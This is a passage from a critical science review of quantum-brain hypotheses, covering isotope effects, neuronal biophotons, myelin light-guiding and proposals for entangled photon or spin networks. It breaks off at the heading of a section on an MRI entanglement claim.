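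If running distance follows the triplet yield, as the fit assumes, a magnet of a few tens of millitesla should considerably calm rats on either lithium isotope. A null result would count heavily against the model. A positive result would be convincing only if compared with a sham magnet that produced the same heat, noise and vibration, since any of these can change how much a rat runs. If the xenon model is right, a strong enough field should also change the anaesthetic dose, and an ordinary MRI magnet is strong enough to test this.

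### Three readings of the isotope results

Fisher's proposal fits lithium best, because lithium can enter a Posner molecule and the lithium-7 nucleus is a magnet about four times as strong as the lithium-6 nucleus. The proposal does not obviously apply to xenon, which does not bind to calcium phosphate, and the result of the calcium experiment was evidence against it.

A radical-pair model is consistent with the calcium result, since calcium need not be near the electrons, and it is the more natural quantum explanation for xenon. But the choice of radicals, the reaction rate and the starting state are all open, and starting the pair as a triplet reverses the direction of the effect. A model with that much freedom can easily fit one ratio, so its agreement with 1.3 is only slight evidence for it.

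For lithium, ordinary chemistry is still the simplest explanation. The isotopes differ by 17% in mass, the older studies found unequal uptake, and the enzymes tested so far respond to both in the same way. Lithium-6 is also more poisonous to mice, with a lethal dose of 13.2 millimoles per kilogram against 15.9 for lithium-7, which is roughly what a general difference in potency would produce. Ordinary chemistry explains the xenon results least well, because it has no mechanism that would produce an effect of the right size. An independent repeat of the mouse experiment, with the gases coded to blind the observers, would therefore reveal more about nuclear spin in the brain than further work on lithium.

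### Why a radical pair is not a quantum state of the brain

If radical pairs explained all of these results, that would show that electron and nuclear spins influence brain chemistry, but not that the brain holds a large or lasting quantum state. A radical pair consists of two electrons, typically a couple of nanometres apart, which stay correlated for microseconds at most. Each pair forms in its own reaction and has no quantum connection with other pairs in the cell. The effect appears only as an average over very many pairs.

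The mechanism does not strictly require entanglement, as Adams and Petruccione point out. Pairs are not entangled if half are up-down and half are down-up, with no phase relation between the two. Even so, a test for the singlet state succeeds on half of these pairs, compared with a quarter for random spins. Nuclei can still shift that proportion and change the products, though less strongly than when every pair starts as a singlet. The reaction leaves ordinary molecules such as hydrogen peroxide or vitamin C, and any effect on a neuron depends on how many of them there are.

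## Do neurons emit, carry and detect light?

A radical pair affects only the chemistry around it, and a Posner molecule diffuses about a twentieth of a millimetre in a second. Light would cross the brain in about a nanosecond, which is one reason some physicists propose that neurons signal to each other with photons. This would require neurons to emit light, something to carry it to the right place, and something there to respond to it. Experiments on living animals have shown that neurons emit light. The evidence that brain tissue can carry it comes from simulations and from slices of dead tissue. The brain does contain light-sensitive proteins, but nobody has shown that any of them responds to light as faint as the brain's own.

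### Where the light comes from

Cells that use oxygen also produce reactive forms of it, which attack fats, proteins and DNA. Some of the products are unstable, such as dioxetanes, which contain a ring of two carbon and two oxygen atoms. These can break into fragments, one of which may be left in an excited state. According to *Ultra-Weak Photon Emission from Crown Ethers Exposed to Fenton's Reagent Fe2+-H2O2*, the main light sources are excited carbonyl groups (a carbon atom double-bonded to an oxygen atom) and an excited form of the oxygen molecule. Most of these lose their energy as heat, but a few emit a photon. *Ultra weak photon emission* (Mould, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2024) describes these photons as by-products of metabolism, whereas fireflies have an enzyme for making light.

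The light is extremely faint. Unstressed tissue emits between about ten and several hundred photons per square centimetre each second, and tissue under strong oxidative stress emits up to 10,000. In a dimly lit room, about 100 trillion photons per second hit the same area. Researchers usually count the photons from tissue with a photomultiplier tube. A photon that hits a thin film in the tube can knock out an electron, which the tube multiplies into a measurable pulse. Even the best tubes miss most photons, and they produce "dark counts", pulses that occur when no light arrives.

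Several experiments link the emission to brain activity. *The concept of biophotonic signaling in the human body and brain* reviews older animal results. In one experiment, the hippocampus emitted more light when high potassium excited its neurons and less when tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks nerve impulses, silenced them. In 1999 Masaki Kobayashi and colleagues imaged the light from a living rat's brain, and its intensity rose and fell with the brain's theta rhythm over six hours. Active neurons burn more oxygen, so both results would be expected if the light were a by-product, and they don't show that any neuron uses it.

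*Photons detected in the active nerve by photographic technique* reports light from a more specific source, the nodes of Ranvier, which are gaps in the insulation around an axon. During electrical stimulation of a nerve, silver ions turned into metallic silver at these nodes. Light can cause this change, as in photographic film, but so can many chemicals, and an active nerve has a lot of chemical activity at these same gaps.

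### Light from human heads

In *Exploring ultraweak photon emissions as optical markers of brain activity*, Casey, DiBerardino and colleagues (2025) reported light from the brains of living people. The team, based in Canada and the United States, seated 20 volunteers in a darkened chamber, with one photomultiplier near the back of the head on the left, another near the right temple and a third pointed away from the volunteer at a wall. Each session had five two-minute tasks, in which volunteers opened or closed their eyes or listened to a repetitive sound. The team recorded brain waves at the same time and got usable data from 18 volunteers.

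The signals from the two head detectors resembled each other more than they resembled the signal from the detector facing the wall, and they varied more, mainly at frequencies below 1 hertz. The photon count often changed when people opened or closed their eyes, rising in some and falling in others. With eyes closed, the counts from the detector at the back of the head and the detector facing the wall both correlated with the strength of the alpha rhythm at the back of the head. The wall detector's correlation is hard to explain if the light came from the brain.

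In *Revisiting Claims of Extracranial Biophoton Detection from the Human Brain*, Salari, Seshan and colleagues (2026) argue that most of this light came from the room. The critics include Christoph Simon, a University of Calgary physicist and a leading advocate of the idea that axons guide light. Casey and colleagues' detectors counted 25,000 to 40,000 photons a second, and the one facing the wall counted more than those facing the head. Salari and colleagues put a volunteer in a light-tight tent inside a dark room, with a similar detector 5 centimetres from the forehead.

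| Condition | Counts per second |
|---|---|
| Detector capped | 22 |
| Dark tent, nobody inside | 27 |
| Dark tent, detector facing a forehead | 40 |
| 10 mm slit in the tent, room lights on, nobody inside | 40,000 |
| The same slit and lights, detector facing a forehead | 25,000 |

With the slit open, the tent looked completely dark to the naked eye, but the counts matched those of the 2025 study. The head also lowered the count, as it would if it blocked stray light. *Protocol for the measurement and analysis of human photoencephalographic signals* (Bonzanni, Rouleau and Murugan, 2025) gives a dark count of only about 1,000 a second for the same tubes, so detector noise cannot explain the earlier figures.

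Stray light could also produce the patterns. Breathing moves the head slightly about once every four seconds, a rate within the frequency range where the head signals differed from the wall signal. Casey and colleagues' threshold for a change between eyes open and eyes closed was about 0.9% of the count. At 25,000 counts a second, that is more than 200 counts a second, whereas the whole head added only 13 in the dark tent.

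Even those 13 counts probably came from the skin. The skull and scalp block nearly all light with a wavelength below 600 nanometres, and the tubes detect very little above it. Detection is best at 700 nanometres, where about 10% of light gets through the skull, 21% gets through the skin, and the tube registers 1.5% of what arrives. Overall, the tube would register about one photon in 3,000. If the brain's surface emitted 1,000 photons per square centimetre each second, all at that wavelength, the detector in the tent would gain less than one count a second.

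Meikle (2026), in *Investigating ultraweak photon emissions as readouts of brain state*, found that weak light passes through skull tissue, which fits the transmission figures showing that a little red light gets through. Meikle also reported links between emission and brain activity, mood and mental fatigue, but these need the same controls as the 2025 study. Better detectors would also help, and *Are Brain–Computer Interfaces Feasible With Integrated Photonic Chips?* points to superconducting detectors that work between 900 and 1,600 nanometres, where light passes through the skull more easily but ordinary tubes cannot detect it.

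### Myelin as a light guide

Brain tissue scatters light strongly, so a photon emitted by one neuron would normally need a guide to reach a particular neuron elsewhere. In *Possible existence of optical communication channels in the brain*, Kumar, Boone and colleagues (2016) proposed that myelin, the fatty sheath that insulates many axons and speeds up nerve impulses, could be that guide.

Light travels more slowly in some materials than in others, and the refractive index measures by how much. When light inside a material of higher index meets a boundary with one of lower index at a shallow enough angle, all of it reflects. Optical fibres work this way. Myelin has an index of 1.44, the inside of the axon 1.38 and the fluid outside 1.34, so light in the sheath can reflect from both surfaces. The limiting angle at the inner surface, measured from the perpendicular, is

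arcsin(1.38/1.44) ≈ 73°

A ray within about 17° of the axon's direction therefore stays in the sheath. Treating light as rays is only a rough approximation here, because the sheath is often barely thicker than one wavelength of light, so Kumar and colleagues solved the full equations for electromagnetic waves on a computer.

In one model, the sheath guides light well only if it is at least as thick as the light's wavelength. The model sets the sheath's thickness at two-thirds of the axon's radius, so even violet light, with a wavelength of 0.4 micrometres, needs an axon at least 1.2 micrometres across, and red light of 0.7 micrometres needs one about 2.1 micrometres across. Many axons in the brain are thinner than this.

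Gentle bends cause little loss. The team estimated that fairly straight axons a millimetre long would lose less than 10% of the light to bending. Light also leaks between neighbouring sheaths that are less than about a wavelength apart. Most of the loss occurs at the nodes of Ranvier, where the sheath is missing for about a micrometre and its layers end one by one on either side. Light spreads out in the gap and scatters from the ends of the layers, and only part of it re-enters the next stretch of sheath.

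| Axon radius | Wavelength | After 2 mm | After 1 cm | After 2 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 µm | 0.61 µm | 96% | 82% | 67% |
| 3 µm | 1.3 µm | 78% | 31% | 10% |
| 1.8 µm | 1.2 µm | 46% | 3% | 0.1% |

Kumar and colleagues calculated the figures for 2 millimetres and 1 centimetre. The last column squares the 1-centimetre figure to get the 2-centimetre one, since each centimetre transmits the same fraction. Two centimetres is about the length of the fibres that connect the touch areas of a macaque's two hemispheres. The first row also assumes that the layers end over a shorter distance at each node than in the other two rows.

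These percentages assume that myelin absorbs almost no light, which nobody has measured directly. Kumar and colleagues inferred it from the low absorption of fat, water and protein at these wavelengths. White matter absorbs more. If myelin absorbed as much as white matter does at 0.4 micrometres, only about 5% of the light would remain after a centimetre, even without other losses. The team thinks other components of white matter, such as pigments in mitochondria, do most of the absorbing.

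The calculations also start with light already travelling in the sheath. Mitochondria, the most likely sources, are inside the axon. In the ray picture, a ray steep enough to enter the sheath from the axon is also steep enough to leave it, so it never becomes trapped. Light from a mitochondrion would have to become trapped by scattering, or through the part of the guided wave that extends slightly into the axon. The fraction that does so could be small, and the simulations don't include this step.

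The same group later modelled nodes and polarisation, the direction in which the light's electric field oscillates. In *Optical polarization evolution and transmission in multi-Ranvier-node axonal myelin-sheath waveguides*, Frede, Zadeh-Haghighi and Simon (2023) simulated light passing through four nodes of a perfectly straight, round axon. The losses multiplied from node to node, as Kumar and colleagues had assumed, and the polarisation pattern largely survived.

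Davies, Rishabh and Simon (2026), in *Modeling Optical Polarization Evolution in Myelinated Axon Waveguides with Realistic Imperfections*, added bends, uneven sheaths and non-circular cross-sections. Bending distorted the light pattern most. In the axon with all three imperfections, the match with the original pattern fell sharply, then recovered to about 0.8 (1 is a perfect match) several times along the axon. The team simulated only half a millimetre of axon, and its measure ignores light that has leaked away. A receiver would also have to be at one of the places where the pattern recovers, and those places would probably shift with the wavelength and the shape of the axon.

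Experiments on real tissue show that its structure steers light to some extent. DePaoli, Gasecka and colleagues (2020), in *Anisotropic light scattering from myelinated axons in the spinal cord*, shone red light through 1-millimetre slices of human and macaque spinal cord. In white matter, where myelinated axons run in parallel, the scattering coefficient was 3.52 per millimetre across the axons and 1.57 along them. Light therefore loses its original direction after about 0.3 millimetres when travelling across the axons and 0.6 millimetres when travelling along them. Grey matter, where the fibres run in all directions, showed no clear difference. Pini, Di Meo and colleagues (2025), in *Anisotropic light propagation in human brain white matter*, found a similar dependence on direction in a sample of human brain.

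Guiding would produce this difference, but so would ordinary scattering, because a bundle of parallel cylinders scatters more light when lit from the side. Better evidence comes from microscope images that DePaoli and colleagues took through slices up to a millimetre thick. Myelin appeared as rings brighter than the axons inside them, although scattering should have blurred such detail. The team called the result "not conclusive". Kumar and colleagues had suggested testing for guiding more directly by feeding light into the sheath of a single isolated axon and measuring what comes out of the far end.

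### What could detect it

Opsins, the family of proteins that detect light in the eye, also occur deep in the brain. The best evidence that one of them works there comes from mice, in which neurons of the hypothalamus carry an opsin called Opn5. When violet light reaches these neurons, the animal's brown fat produces less heat. *Searching for the brain's quantum network* (Markandeya, 2022) reports Simon's suggestion that opsins able to respond to outside light might also respond to photons emitted much closer to them. But the outside light was far brighter than any light a brain emits. It is also uncertain how much the mouse finding applies to people, whose thicker skulls let almost no violet light through.

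Other candidate detectors have less support. Cytochrome oxidase, an enzyme that helps mitochondria use oxygen, contains pigments that absorb light. Older work suggested that the centrosome, which organises a cell's microtubules, can detect infrared. Cells also contain flavins, which absorb light and appear in several radical-pair models. Most large biological molecules absorb light of some wavelength, but a detector must also turn the absorption into a change in the cell that heat does not cause just as often.

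Rods, the eye's cells for dim light, can detect single photons. A membrane packed with the opsin rhodopsin absorbs well under 1% of the light that crosses it, so each rod has a stack of about a thousand flat discs of this membrane. A rod holds about a hundred million rhodopsin molecules, and when a photon changes one molecule, a chain of enzymes amplifies that change into an electrical signal.

In 2016 Jonathan Tinsley, Alipasha Vaziri and colleagues tested whether a person can notice a single photon. Their source produced photons in pairs, so detecting one confirmed that the other was on its way to the eye. In each trial, a volunteer whose eyes had adapted to the dark said which of two time intervals had contained the photon. Three volunteers completed more than 30,000 trials, about 2,400 of which had a confirmed single photon. They chose correctly 51.6% of the time, when guessing would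 give 50%, and 60% when they felt most confident. So even with rods, which are specialised for detecting light, people detect single photons only slightly better than by guessing. Nobody has found a neuron in the brain with anything like a rod's stack of discs.

### One photon a minute

Kumar and colleagues measured light from slices of mouse brain and estimated that a neuron emits about one photon a minute. Neurons fire roughly 10 to 100 times as often. The estimate could be too high, because the experimenters strongly stimulated the slices with glutamate. It could also be far too low, because the detector picked up only the light that escaped, and photons travelling in myelin would mostly stay inside the tissue.

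Suppose that a receiver can time each event to within a tenth of a second. A minute then has 600 slots, each with or without an event. If the chance of an event in a slot is p, the most information that a minute can carry, in bits, is

600 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]

With one photon a minute, p is 1/600 and the limit is about 11 bits. With 10 to 100 nerve impulses a minute, the limit is 73 to 390 bits.

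This comparison overstates how much information the photons could carry, because it assumes that a neuron can choose when each photon leaves. Oxidation emits photons at random moments, and a neuron could at most raise or lower the average rate. If it can switch between no light and an average of one photon a minute, information theory limits it to 1/(e ln 2), or about 0.53, bits a minute, even with a noiseless receiver. If 31% of the photons reach the end of the axon, as in the second row of the table of axons, the limit falls to 0.16 bits a minute, or one bit every six minutes. Noise lowers it further. Heat triggers a false signal in a primate's rod about once every two or three minutes, so even a rod at the end of that axon would produce about as many false signals as real ones.

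The speed of light is little help when photons reach the receiver minutes apart. A photon crosses a centimetre of myelin in about 5×10⁻¹¹ seconds, while a nerve impulse takes about a millisecond.

Kumar and colleagues reply that 10¹¹ neurons would still emit more than a billion photons a second, while some estimates put the information in conscious experience below 100 bits a second. But a large total doesn't make any single connection faster. By the same calculation, the brain produces 10 to 100 billion nerve impulses a second, and each impulse can reach thousands of synapses, while a photon is absorbed once. Michal Cifra, who studies this light at the Czech Academy of Sciences, measured about one photon per yeast cell every 15 minutes. He told Markandeya that the signals are too weak for communication. For light to rival impulses, neurons would have to emit far more photons inside the tissue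 than anyone has detected outside it.

### Whether the light is quantum

All light consists of photons, but most light behaves as a classical wave would. The biophysicist Fritz-Albert Popp, who coined the word "biophoton", argued that the light from living things is coherent, like a laser's. The main evidence was the statistics of photon counts. If an experimenter counts photons in many equal intervals, laser light gives a variance equal to the mean count n. This is called a Poisson distribution. Light from many independent sources, such as a lamp, gives

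variance = n + n²/M

Here M is roughly the counting time divided by the time over which the light wave keeps a steady phase. Light covering the whole visible range keeps a steady phase for about 3×10⁻¹⁵ seconds, so a one-second count has an M of about 4×10¹⁴. With 40 photons per count, the extra term is about 4×10⁻¹², far too small to measure. Light from a lamp this faint would pass the same test as laser light, so a Poisson distribution is not evidence of coherence.

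Cifra and colleagues reviewed the published counts in 2015, and Gassab and colleagues cite critical analyses of this kind in concluding that evidence of coherent or nonclassical light from living things remains limited. Photon counts with a variance below their mean would be better evidence, because no classical wave can produce them. But every missed photon makes the counts more random, so this pattern is hard to detect. If a source emitted photons perfectly regularly in all directions, 5 centimetres from a tube like the one in Salari and colleagues' tent, the tube would register about one photon in 700, and the variance would be only 0.14% below the mean. Even without dark counts, an experimenter would have to record one-second counts for more than three months to be confident of the difference.

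## Entangled photons and spins as a network in the brain

Light from neurons could play a quantum role even if its photon counts look like those of a lamp, because a single photon can be entangled with the molecule that emitted it. A few physicists think the brain uses such photons to entangle molecules in different neurons.

### Why photons

Body heat produces almost no visible light. A photon of orange light, with a wavelength λ of 0.6 micrometres, has an energy hc/λ of about 2 electronvolts. The thermal energy kT at 37 °C is 0.027 electronvolts, about 77 times less, so the chance that heat excites a molecule enough to emit such a photon is around e⁻⁷⁷, or 4×10⁻³⁴. By Planck's radiation law, a square centimetre of tissue at body temperature would emit about one photon of visible light (up to 0.7 micrometres) every 80 days, whereas experimenters count ten or more a second. Heat also does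 little to a photon in flight, because photons have no charge and passing ions do not pull on them.

The main obstacle is that tissue absorbs photons and scatters them off course. Shi, Galvez and Alfano (2016), in *Photon Entanglement Through Brain Tissue*, tested whether the photons that get through stay entangled. They used a laser and a crystal to make pairs of near-infrared photons with entangled polarisations, and sent one photon of each pair through a slice of preserved rat brain. On a scale from 0 to 1, entanglement was 0.93 without tissue, 0.90 after 400 micrometres of cortex and 0.55 after 200 micrometres of kidney. After a 40-micrometre brain slice, the CHSH value was 2.76, above the classical limit of 2.

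Shi and colleagues suggest that the brain's network of neurons may channel the photons' quantum state. Ordinary scattering explains the results more simply, since the entanglement dropped sharply as the slices dried out and scattered more light. The method also counts only pairs in which both photons reach a detector, so it leaves out lost photons. *Discerning Amyloid‑β and Tau Pathologies with Learning-Based Quantum Sensing* uses similar measurements to compare brain tissue from healthy mice and mice with Alzheimer's-like disease. In all this work the photons come from a laboratory source, so the results concern how tissue transmits entanglement, not whether neurons produce it.

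### Simon's proposal

Simon (2018), in *Can quantum physics help solve the hard problem of consciousness?*, proposes that experience is related to a large entangled state of spins, which neurons continually create and renew by exchanging photons through their axons. The entangled whole would be what feels unified. The proposal combines photons, which travel well but are hard to store, with nuclear spins, some of which keep their state but stay where they are. Using light would also solve a problem with Fisher's proposal, in which entanglement travels only as fast as molecules diffuse.

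Engineers already build quantum networks in this way. A Chinese satellite has used photons to distribute entanglement over 1,200 kilometres, and spins in diamond have stored a quantum state for more than a second at room temperature. Simon cites such progress as a reason to take the idea of a warm quantum brain more seriously than physicists did in 2000. But diamond is a rigid crystal with few magnetic nuclei, while a molecule in a neuron tumbles in water, which is full of magnetic hydrogen nuclei.

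People also stay conscious in MRI scanners, although the scanner's magnetic field changes the energy of every spin in the brain. Simon adopts Fisher's answer, which is to store the state in several nuclei of one molecule whose spins add up to zero. In a singlet, the terms |↑↓⟩ and |↓↑⟩ have the same energy in a uniform field, so the phase between them stays constant. This protects only spins that are in the same field. To form an image, a scanner varies its field by tens of millitesla per metre, which would turn a singlet shared by two phosphorus nuclei a centimetre apart into a triplet in about 10⁻⁴ seconds. A photon would therefore have to entangle the joint states of two groups of nuclei, which is harder than entangling two single nuclei.

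### Passing a state from one spin to another

Suppose that a spin emits a horizontally polarised photon (H) if it is up and a vertically polarised one (V) if it is down. If the spin starts in a superposition of up and down, the result is the entangled state

(|↑⟩|H⟩ + |↓⟩|V⟩)/√2

The photon then travels to a second spin, which absorbs it and ends up pointing up for H and down for V. This leaves the two spins entangled, although they have never met:

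(|↑↑⟩ + |↓↓⟩)/√2

Alternatively, both spins emit photons, and a device between them measures the two photons together. If it detects that the polarisations differ without revealing which photon had which, the spins become entangled. Simon told Markandeya that the closest engineered comparison is probably a quantum computer in which photons link separate traps, each holding some ions.

| Step | Candidate in the brain | What experiments have shown |
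|---|---|---|
| A spin emits a photon that matches its state | excited oxygen, radical pairs | neurons emit light, but nobody has linked a photon to a spin |
| The photon travels | myelin sheath | dead tissue steers light to some extent |
| A second spin takes on the photon's state | cryptochrome or a similar protein | light produces radical pairs, but nobody has seen a photon's state transferred |
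| A device measures two photons together | none | nothing |
| The spins keep the state | nuclear spins, perhaps phosphorus | no measurement in the proposed clusters |

Simon proposes the oxygen molecule as the emitter. One of its excited forms is a likely source of the light from neurons, and its ordinary form has two unpaired electrons. Their spin might transfer the state between the photon and a nearby nucleus, which would store it. But the electron spin of oxygen dissolved in water loses its direction within about 0.01 nanoseconds, while an electron usually needs tens of nanoseconds or more to exchange its state with a nucleus.

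Simon told Markandeya that the crucial evidence would be a change in this faint light under a magnetic field, which would tie the photons to radical pairs. Such a change would show that spins influence how much light is emitted, but not that any photon is entangled with a spin, because a field can change the yield of a radical-pair reaction without that entanglement.

Besides being lost, photons travelling along an axon may lose their superposition of polarisations. Davies and colleagues simulated one pattern of polarised light at a time, and they point out that nobody has tested whether superpositions of different patterns survive. In an axon that was not perfectly round, one pattern kept its form much better than the other. The patterns may also travel at different speeds. If the speeds differ by one part in ten thousand, one pattern arrives about 5×10⁻¹⁵ seconds after the other over a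 centimetre. That delay is longer than the coherence time of light spanning the visible range, so the polarisation could be inferred from the arrival time and the superposition would decohere.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that proteins like cryptochrome could receive the photon, if such proteins exist deep in the brain. Cryptochrome produces a radical pair when it absorbs light, but the pair normally starts as a singlet whatever the photon's polarisation. To transfer the photon's polarisation state to the spins, horizontally and vertically polarised photons would have to produce different spin states, without leaving any other trace in the cell of which kind arrived.

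Measuring two photons together is even less plausible. The measurement must not reveal which photon came from which spin, so the photons have to arrive within about 3×10⁻¹⁵ seconds of each other. If two neurons each emit one photon a minute at random, their photons would coincide this closely about once in 19 billion years. If every neuron could be paired with a thousand others, the whole brain would average one coincidence every three hours. Light with a narrower range of wavelengths would allow a longer window, but a window a hundred times longer would still give only one coincidence every two minutes across the whole brain.

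### What loss does to the network

A lost photon wastes an attempt and also carries away a record of whether the spin that emitted it was up or down. This decoheres the spin and destroys any entanglement it already had. Engineers avoid this by using one spin to emit photons and another to store the state, as in Simon's pairing of oxygen with a nucleus. They also use detectors to show which attempts worked, and repeat the rest. Nobody has proposed how a neuron would do this.

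To feed one large entangled state, new links have to form before old ones decay. If each neuron emits r photons a minute, a fraction T of them create links, and each link lasts τ minutes, the average number of links per neuron at any moment is

2rTτ

The factor of 2 appears because each link joins two neurons. In a randomly connected network, a large connected group appears only when this average exceeds 1. The table uses one photon a minute for r and takes T from the transmission figures of Kumar and colleagues.

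| Axon radius | Wavelength | Link lifetime needed, 2 mm axon | Link lifetime needed, 1 cm axon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 µm | 0.61 µm | 31 s | 37 s |
| 3 µm | 1.3 µm | 38 s | 97 s |
| 1.8 µm | 1.2 µm | 65 s | 17 min |

These lifetimes assume that every photon enters the sheath and that a suitable spin absorbs every photon that arrives. If only one photon in ten entered the sheath and spins absorbed only one in ten of those, the lifetimes would be a hundred times longer, from nearly an hour to more than a day. Kumar and colleagues estimate that nuclear spins in the brain stay coherent for tens of milliseconds, though they think much longer times are possible. Even a few seconds, the more realistic estimate for Posner molecules, would be much too short.

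Simon considers the brain's roughly one billion photons a second more than enough, even if a person consciously takes in up to 100,000 bits a second. But the photons would not produce one connected state. With 31% transmission and links that last one second, about 500 million links would exist at any moment among 100 billion neurons, and nearly all would join isolated pairs. Simon thinks small structures such as the midbrain are somewhat better candidates because light travels a shorter distance in them. Based on the table, shorter axons seem to help most when the axon is thin, but a smaller region does not otherwise seem to give each neuron more links.

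The true emission rate may be much higher than one photon a minute. But if links last a second and the photons travel along the same centimetre of axon, each neuron would have to emit about a hundred photons a minute, assuming no other losses. If only one in a hundred arriving photons makes a link, the required rate rises to 10,000 a minute.

### Entangled pairs from myelin

Liu, Chen and Ao (2024) calculated in *Entangled biphoton generation in myelin sheath* that a different source, the fat molecules in myelin, could emit infrared photons in entangled pairs. They hope this will help explain how millions of neurons fire in sync.

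The tails of these molecules are full of bonds between carbon and hydrogen, which vibrate like springs. A vibrating bond can have only certain energies, and the gaps between them shrink as the energy rises. In the model, the first two excited levels are 0.33 and 0.64 electronvolts above the lowest. A bond at the second excited level can therefore emit a photon of about 0.31 electronvolts and then one of about 0.33, a sequence physicists call a cascade.

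Liu and colleagues treat the sheath as a closed cylinder, which acts on light rather as an organ pipe acts on sound and allows only certain frequencies:

ω = c√((χ/b)² + (nπ/L)²)

Here b is the outer radius of the sheath, L its length, n a whole number and χ one of a fixed list of numbers that depend on the pattern of the light across the cylinder. The photons' energies must add up to 0.64 electronvolts. If allowed frequencies lie close to the bond's own frequencies on either side, the pair can share the energy in more than one way. With A and A′ for one way of sharing it and B and B′ for another, the simplest case is

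(|A⟩|A′⟩ + |B⟩|B′⟩)/√2

The photons are therefore entangled in frequency, whereas Simon's scheme would probably use polarisation. If one allowed frequency exactly matches the bond's, that frequency dominates and the entanglement nearly disappears.

Liu and colleagues used entropy to measure the degree of entanglement, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (maximum). For an axon 2 micrometres in radius, it ranged from 0 to 0.65, and values above 0.5 occurred mainly when the sheath was 0.8 to 1.1 micrometres thick. They note that these proportions are close to those of real axons, and that myelin thins with age while neurodegenerative disease becomes more common. But thinner myelin also slows nerve impulses, so that pattern does not favour entanglement as the explanation. They conclude that the sheath can generate "a significant number of entangled photon pairs", but entropy measures how entangled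 each pair is, and they did not calculate how many pairs a living axon would emit.

### Whether the pairs would form and survive

Liu and colleagues call their model "very crude". Its most important simplification is to treat the outside of the sheath as a perfect conductor, which reflects all light, although myelin is an insulator. Photons of 0.33 electronvolts have a wavelength of about 3.8 micrometres, several times the thickness of the sheath. In Kumar and colleagues' model, a sheath guides light well only if it is at least one wavelength thick. By that standard, much of this light would leak out.

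The formula also uses the speed of light in a vacuum. Light travels about 1.4 times more slowly in myelin, so the same patterns would fit a cylinder 1.4 times narrower. The favoured outer radius of 2.8–3.1 micrometres would shrink to 2.0–2.2 micrometres, barely more than the radius of the bare axon. The match with real axons therefore depends on using the vacuum speed. Even in the original model, a fibre less than about 3 micrometres across, including its sheath, emits no photon pairs, which excludes many axons in the brain.

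The model also requires a bond to start at the second excited level, but heat puts only about four bonds in 100 billion there. Liu and colleagues rely on infrared photons released by metabolism, but these too are predicted by a calculation. According to Scientia's *Light, Energy, and the Living Nerve*, Bo Song and colleagues calculated that a reaction in mitochondria should emit photons of about 0.36 electronvolts. One such photon has too little energy to lift a bond by two levels.

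An excited bond would rarely emit light. In the model, emitting a photon takes about 10⁻⁴ seconds, but these vibrations typically lose their energy as heat in about 10⁻¹¹ seconds. The chance of emitting one photon is therefore about one in 10⁷, and the chance of emitting both is about one in 10¹⁴. An earlier paper, *Cell vibron polariton in the myelin sheath of nerve* (2019), proposes that light and many vibrating bonds merge into a joint state. Liu and colleagues suggest that this would make thermal disturbances negligible, but they left such states out of their calculation.

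Any photons that did emerge would not travel far, because water absorbs most light of this wavelength within about a tenth of a millimetre and makes up a large part of myelin and most of the axon. Kumar and colleagues' transmission figures do not apply, because they cover wavelengths only up to 1.3 micrometres. Liu and colleagues suggest that entanglement swapping, the joint measurement of two photons described above, could extend the links from neuron to neuron, but they do not say what would perform the measurement.

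Body heat doesn't interfere with detecting visible photons, but it is a serious problem in the infrared. A surface at body temperature emits about 10¹⁵ photons per square centimetre per second with energies between 0.31 and 0.33 electronvolts, and a detector would have to pick out the entangled pairs from this background. Yong-Cong Chen, one of the three researchers, told New Scientist that detecting the pairs in a living animal such as a mouse "would be quite difficult" (The Quantum Insider, *Researchers Explore Quantum Entanglement’s Potential Role in Neural Synchronization*, 2024).

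### From photon pairs to synchronised firing

To connect the photons to neurons, Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which infrared light at about 53.5 terahertz changed the activity of potassium channels. They speculate that the two photons of a pair could entangle channels in different places, so that when one channel opens it affects the other. They match the energy released by a carbon-hydrogen bond to that of three excited carbon-oxygen bonds in a channel, which is 0.66 electronvolts. But this is the energy of both photons together, so both would have to go to the same channel, and neither would be left to connect it to another.

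Entanglement would not let the channels signal to each other either. *Photon entanglement could explain the rapid brain signals behind consciousness* (2024) nevertheless suggests that the photons may "communicate instantly". At most, two channels would open at the same time more often than expected by chance. Ordinary photons emitted at the same moment would have the same effect, because simply absorbing a photon does not reveal whether it was entangled.

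In *Physicists, stop looking for consciousness in quantum mechanics*, the neuroscientist Kukushkin argues that the synchronisation of neurons is not a puzzle. Neurons excite and inhibit one another in loops, and activity circulating in a loop keeps its neurons in step. Kukushkin grants that nerve impulses in the cortex begin more abruptly than the standard model predicts, and that entangled photons could explain this by opening many sodium channels at once. But the 2006 study that reported the abrupt start offered simpler biological explanations, and Kukushkin compares the quantum explanation to treating missing keys as evidence of ghosts. Kukushkin adds that even if entanglement did synchronise neurons, this would reveal nothing about consciousness.

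Chen has been cautious too, saying of consciousness, "We won't say there is a direct connection." Bo Song and Yousheng Shu, who worked on the potassium-channel experiment, told New Scientist that bringing entanglement into brain science was "rather speculative in nature".

Later writers have not always been as cautious. *Time-Irreversible Quantum-Classical Dynamics of Molecular Models in the Brain* (2025) states that the carbon-hydrogen bonds "were observed to radiate entangled photon pairs", although Liu and colleagues only predicted this by calculation. Arias-Carrión, Ortega-Robles and Manjarrez (2026), in *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness*, found no study that had demonstrated entanglement in neural tissue by the standards physicists apply to controlled quantum systems.

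Biological molecules can produce entangled photons under other conditions. *Generation of photonic entanglement in green fluorescent proteins* describes experiments in which a fluorescent protein emitted entangled pairs when driven by laser pulses unlike anything in a neuron.

*Psychedelics and the quantum brain* outlines an experiment that would avoid the question of where the photons come from, though it describes the experiment as currently out of reach. Researchers would send entangled photons to two distant parts of a brain, where each photon would release a drug molecule, and compare the effect with that of unentangled photons arriving together. If every arriving photon released a molecule, whatever the photon's properties, the two cases would give the same result. To show a difference, the release would have to depend on the photons' polarisation or frequency, and the experimenters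 would have to vary which property they tested at each end, as in a CHSH test.

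## An MRI signal read as evidence of entanglement

Nobody has detected entangled photons coming from neurons, but Christian Kerskens and David López Pérez at Trinity College Dublin think they may have detected entangled protons in living human brains. They published the claim in 2022 in *Experimental indications of non-classical brain functions*. They used an ordinary MRI scanner, whose magnet slightly aligns the spins of the protons (hydrogen nuclei) in the brain's water. Radio pulses tip the spins, and a coil picks up the magnetic field they produce as they rotate.

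### A burst with every heartbeat

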